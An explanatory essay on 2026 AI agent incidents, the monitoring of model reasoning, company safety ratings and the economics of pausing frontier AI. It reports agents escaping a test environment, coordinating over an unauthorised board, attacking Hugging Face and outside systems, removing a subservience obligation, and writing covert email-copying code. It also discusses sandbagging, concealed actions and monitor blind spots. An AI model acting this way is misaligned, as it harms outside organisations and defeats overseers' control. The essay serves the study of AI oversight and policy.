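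Forkast reports that monitoring only a model's actions, without reading its reasoning, worked better on Astra than on Sol. It also reports that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams publicly expressed deep concern about the decline in readable reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that wider use of "opaque recurrence" could destroy the monitoring of reasoning altogether. A model with opaque recurrence carries its thinking from one step to the next in a form that people can't read. Watching actions is a useful alternative, but reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it.

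Earlier results from the UK AI Security Institute also suggest that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The institute tried to detect sandbagging by reading models' words and by examining their internal activity. With small models, reading their words became less accurate on harder tasks, but examining internal activity worked well regardless of difficulty. Both methods became less accurate when a larger model did a complex task using outside tools. This may be partly because models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, which monitors misclassify as deliberate.

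### Agents that reached outside systems

According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days during a cybersecurity test, from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard OpenAI had lost control, because its staff couldn't stop an attack they didn't know about.

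People were responsible for the conditions that made the attack possible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines, among other things, "difficult tasks without a safe exit" and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests. Inc. Russia describes the task as almost impossible and attributes the agents' escape to faults in OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has since added ways to halt dangerous tasks and a 24-hour response team.

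The agents were responsible for the rest. They communicated through an unauthorised message board, left the test environment, entered another company's computers and compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI calls these actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in, but the agents would still have attacked an outsider to solve the test if they had found a way out. A robustly safe system would have stayed within its task even when it could leave the test environment.

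Anthropic has had similar incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of a Claude model entering outside systems without permission. If a test is mistakenly connected to the real internet, a model may take a real company for a practice target, so misconfiguration could explain such a case better than it explains the Hugging Face attack. Still, a safe model should stop when it sees signs that a target is real.

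OpenAI published six more reports on 16 September, covering behaviour it had seen over the previous six months. In one of the cases, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such cases.

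In another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to see it, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injections (hidden instructions). If that is right, a safety method caused a new failure, and a test of that resistance would have shown only the benefit.

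### What outsiders can count

Known incidents could be increasing because systems are getting less safe, because companies use them more, or because companies disclose more. The available figures aren't enough to tell which. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list kept by the AI security company Manifold Security. The list contains 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent took harmful actions its operator hadn't intended. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the full cause, and 12% identified the exact model.

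If time horizons double every four months, then by the time the public learns of a typical incident, systems can handle tasks about 50% longer than when it happened. Manifold's list of incidents is also probably far from complete. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which it called one of at least 80 incidents. That is more than Manifold lists for all companies, although the two may define an incident differently. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

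Neither figure is adjusted for how much work the agents did. OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. With that much growth, safety methods could improve enough to cut incidents per hour of computing to a tenth, and the public would still face ten times as many incidents.

Better figures may come from outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold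 material to protect security or its intellectual property.

### How developers and reviewers rate the risk

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company had learned that its earlier confidence was too high, not that a new model was more dangerous. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, even though sandbox escapes in tests had fallen sharply.

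The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that safety measures for AI in general aren't keeping up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades companies rather than systems. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, from risk assessment to preparation for severe failures.

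| Company | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| xAI | D− | F |

The 2024 grades come from the United Nations University. The three leading companies have improved only slightly in nineteen months. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The Independent quotes that edition's description of existential safety as "the sector's core structural failure" and its reference to a "widening gap". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers that year also found that all three leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

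The index is better evidence about how companies are managed than about how their AI systems behave. A company could raise its grade by publishing more documents or hiring more outside testers without making its models behave better. A poor grade is still informative, since a company that doesn't look for serious faults is unlikely to find them.

### Making the case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. The Hugging Face attack involved experimental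 models inside a research environment, so a safety case written for their release would have come too late.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what such an argument might look like. It breaks the risk from misalignment into eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have a severe hidden fault that affects nearly everything it does. Another is that, if a model did have such a fault, Anthropic's defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

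Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of such a fault is 2% and that the defences would fail against it 40% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%. Now suppose that models get better at recognising tests, which makes a fault easier to miss, and at hiding their reasoning, which makes the defences easier to evade. If developers had to revise the figures to 5% and 60%, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 3%, nearly four times as high, because the same change in the models had weakened both layers of protection.

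Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that a model may know it is being tested without researchers detecting this. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* adds that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier Claude models at concealing its actions in several tests, especially when monitors couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic still considers the model's ability to act covertly low enough that developers can count on detecting harmful actions in high-stakes situations.

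Another difficulty with writing a safety case before training is that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models, and Anthropic warns in its report that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. The part about containment is easier to support because engineers can check before a run starts whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether agents can stop when a task is impossible, and whether someone is watching them.

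## Whether the size of the change argues for going slower

A developer that can't yet show a training run would be safe can postpone the run until it can. If AI could multiply growth or cure most diseases, each year of delay would deprive people of large benefits. But a system able to do those things could also do more damage, so the size of the change is a reason both to hurry and to take care. Economists have tried to work out which reason is stronger.

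### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats the problem as a choice of how long to use AI. In his simplest model, consumption grows at a rate *g* while AI is in use, but each year also brings a chance *δ* that AI kills everyone. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should stop when

*v* = *g* ÷ *δ*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about six today, based on what people pay to avoid danger. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

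In his main example, *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, so people should stop when *v* reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with *γ*. If *γ* is one, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Then *v* rises by 0.1 a year, so it takes 40 years to go from six to ten. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction has reached 33%.

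If *γ* is two, extra consumption loses value faster, so people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4.4% risk. If *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, *g* ÷ *δ* is only five, so they should never start. It is alarming that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be optimal in this model. The result is more useful as a warning about how much depends on *γ*, which nobody can measure for people 55 times as rich as those alive today.

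The same assumptions give the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for a given rise in income.

| Rise in income | Acceptable risk if *γ* is 1 | Acceptable risk if *γ* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, about what electricity added in the United States in 1899–1929 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 32%, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Fourteenfold, as in the world since 1820 | 31% | 13% |
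| Unlimited | Any risk short of certainty | 14% |

A larger gain therefore justifies a larger risk, but if *γ* is two, the size of the gain soon stops making much difference. Even infinite wealth would justify hardly more risk than another fourteenfold rise in wealth would.

Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. Suppose AI leads to medicines that cut the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If people also discount the future by 1% a year, the value of their remaining life rises from 50 years to about 67. They would break even on a 25% risk of immediate death, whatever the value of *γ* and even if they got no richer. This calculation includes only people already alive. Anyone who also counts the loss of all later generations should accept much less risk.

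The simple model leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Its yearly risk is fixed, so people can only use AI or stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the view that AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build the systems. Jones's slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list a follow-up paper on how much to spend to reduce the risk.

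A rough calculation shows how much waiting would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose AI will raise growth from 2% a year to 10%. A year's delay then leaves consumption about 8% lower at every later date while the fast growth lasts. With *γ* at one, this initially lowers well-being by 0.08 ÷ 6, or about 1.3%, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.3 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold is about 0.15 points, or one in 650.

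The case for delay depends on what developers would do with the time. An online extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, includes the option of a pause. A coding error affected its original results on pauses, and the corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases where the original code did not.

### When it pays to wait and learn

Most possible harms fall well short of extinction, and society may discover them gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might be open to serious misuse. If it is, some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to stop using it. Time without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing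 a disaster each year. After five years without one, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 25%.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt such a technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Firms will tend to adopt it too quickly, because other people bear part of the harm.

Their more surprising result is that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. A sector that waits a year loses one year's benefit, but if it adopts too early, it may get stuck with a harm that grows as the technology becomes more powerful. Suppose the benefit this year is worth 10, and adopting now brings a 3% chance of a permanent harm that costs 20 in its first year. People discount future costs by 10% a year.

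| How fast the harm grows | Total cost if it happens | Expected cost of adopting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 250 | 7.5 | Adopt |
| 6% a year | 500 | 15 | Wait |
| Not at all | 200 | 6 | Adopt |

The result reverses if the harm is small compared with the benefits, or if it doesn't grow with the technology's power. Faster progress then mainly raises the benefits, so society should adopt the technology sooner. For example, a chatbot that sometimes gives bad recipes does about the same harm however fast AI improves, whereas an agent that can break into computer systems does more harm as its hacking improves.

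Learning from a quiet record works less well for AI, because developers keep replacing the system that earned it.

### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei argued that developers should slow the pace at which they make AI more capable, so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* is also the name of a staff letter, to which his essay links. He proposed three steps:

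- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
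- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from inside a developer's own tests.

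In February, seven months earlier, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction by dropping a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the new condition, Anthropic need not pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, though a company can reasonably doubt that pausing alone would make the world safer.

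Both companies have nevertheless stopped some of their work since then. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Anthropic described its own summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company | When | What it stopped | For how long |
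|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | External cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | From November 2026 | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. So even a short pause can be useful if a company knows what to look for. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*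 (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors, and that they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs.

Anthropic delayed its next training run from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay shortens the horizon on any given date by about a fifth. Anthropic kept smaller-scale research going, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so the real effect is probably smaller. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other staff.

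### What governments and companies will accept

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may make companies more careful, but these measures don't limit how fast they develop AI.

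Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI, and he had already rejected Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back voluntarily, but Amodei wants a law because others might not.

Under the plan outlined in Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, developers would have to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it. Public agencies or licensed testers could block dangerous models, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Lotz (2026)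 reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Diario TI points out that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

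### The objections to slowing down

Most critics first object that rivals would carry on. Minyang Jiang, an executive at the lending company Credibly, argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that slowing down gives ground to whoever doesn't. Amodei answers that a law would bind American companies equally, and that restrictions on chip exports and better protection against theft would hold China back. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to manage the risk.

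That reply looks weaker given how small the American lead is. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of that length by the United States alone could use up the whole lead, so his plan needs either Chinese cooperation or very effective export controls. The first reactions from China were hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development. In late September, however, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

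Delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei knows this firsthand, because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He replies that progress would still seem fast, since pacing means taking time over safety, not halting. This is a fair answer for a delay of weeks. But if AI is as good at medicine as he expects, a delay of two years could lead to many more deaths, and it would need to reduce risk by a correspondingly large amount.

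A third objection is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Amodei once found this convincing, but he now thinks today's models are good enough to learn from. His waiting period also partly answers the objection, because researchers could study a new model for safety before anyone used it to build a stronger one. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research, since much of it also improves capability, and at Anthropic the company itself makes that decision.

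Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that AI companies could save billions by selling the models they already have, and that regulation might hurt their cheaper rivals. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. The blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had told investors about the delay in October, when a false statement could have brought legal trouble. A selfish motive is a good reason to have outsiders check on the companies, though it wouldn't make slowing down wrong. thezvi welcomes embedded evaluators for that purpose but says companies have not given them everything that "employee-like access" promised.

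He also presses Amodei on whether a full pause would be desirable if every country joined. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but that reason wouldn't apply if they paused too. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply, though whether people can build it safely is the question in dispute.

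### If AI is only as big as electricity

Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity should accept less risk of catastrophe than someone who expects explosive growth, because there is less to gain. Delay would also sacrifice less growth. Electricity added about 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth, so on Jones's assumptions a six-week delay to a similar technology would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 9,000. With growth of 10%, the reduction would have to be one in 650.

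But people who expect modest effects often think the chance of extinction is tiny too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative. If they're right, slowing frontier AI development would sacrifice little, but it might also achieve little because there may be no such risk to reduce.

The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues on practical grounds that a slowdown would give firms time to catch up, much as factories needed time to rearrange their work around electric motors. By August 2025, people were using generative AI for only 5.7% of working hours, and few firms had reorganised around it. But firms can reorganise around today's models while developers build better ones. A pause would help mainly if firms are putting off the work because they expect a better model in six months.

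On this view, it makes more sense to slow the use of AI where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as in power grids and hospitals, than to slow its development. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend something close to this. Slowing use would offer little protection against a system that escaped during testing, however, because such a system could do harm before anyone deployed it.
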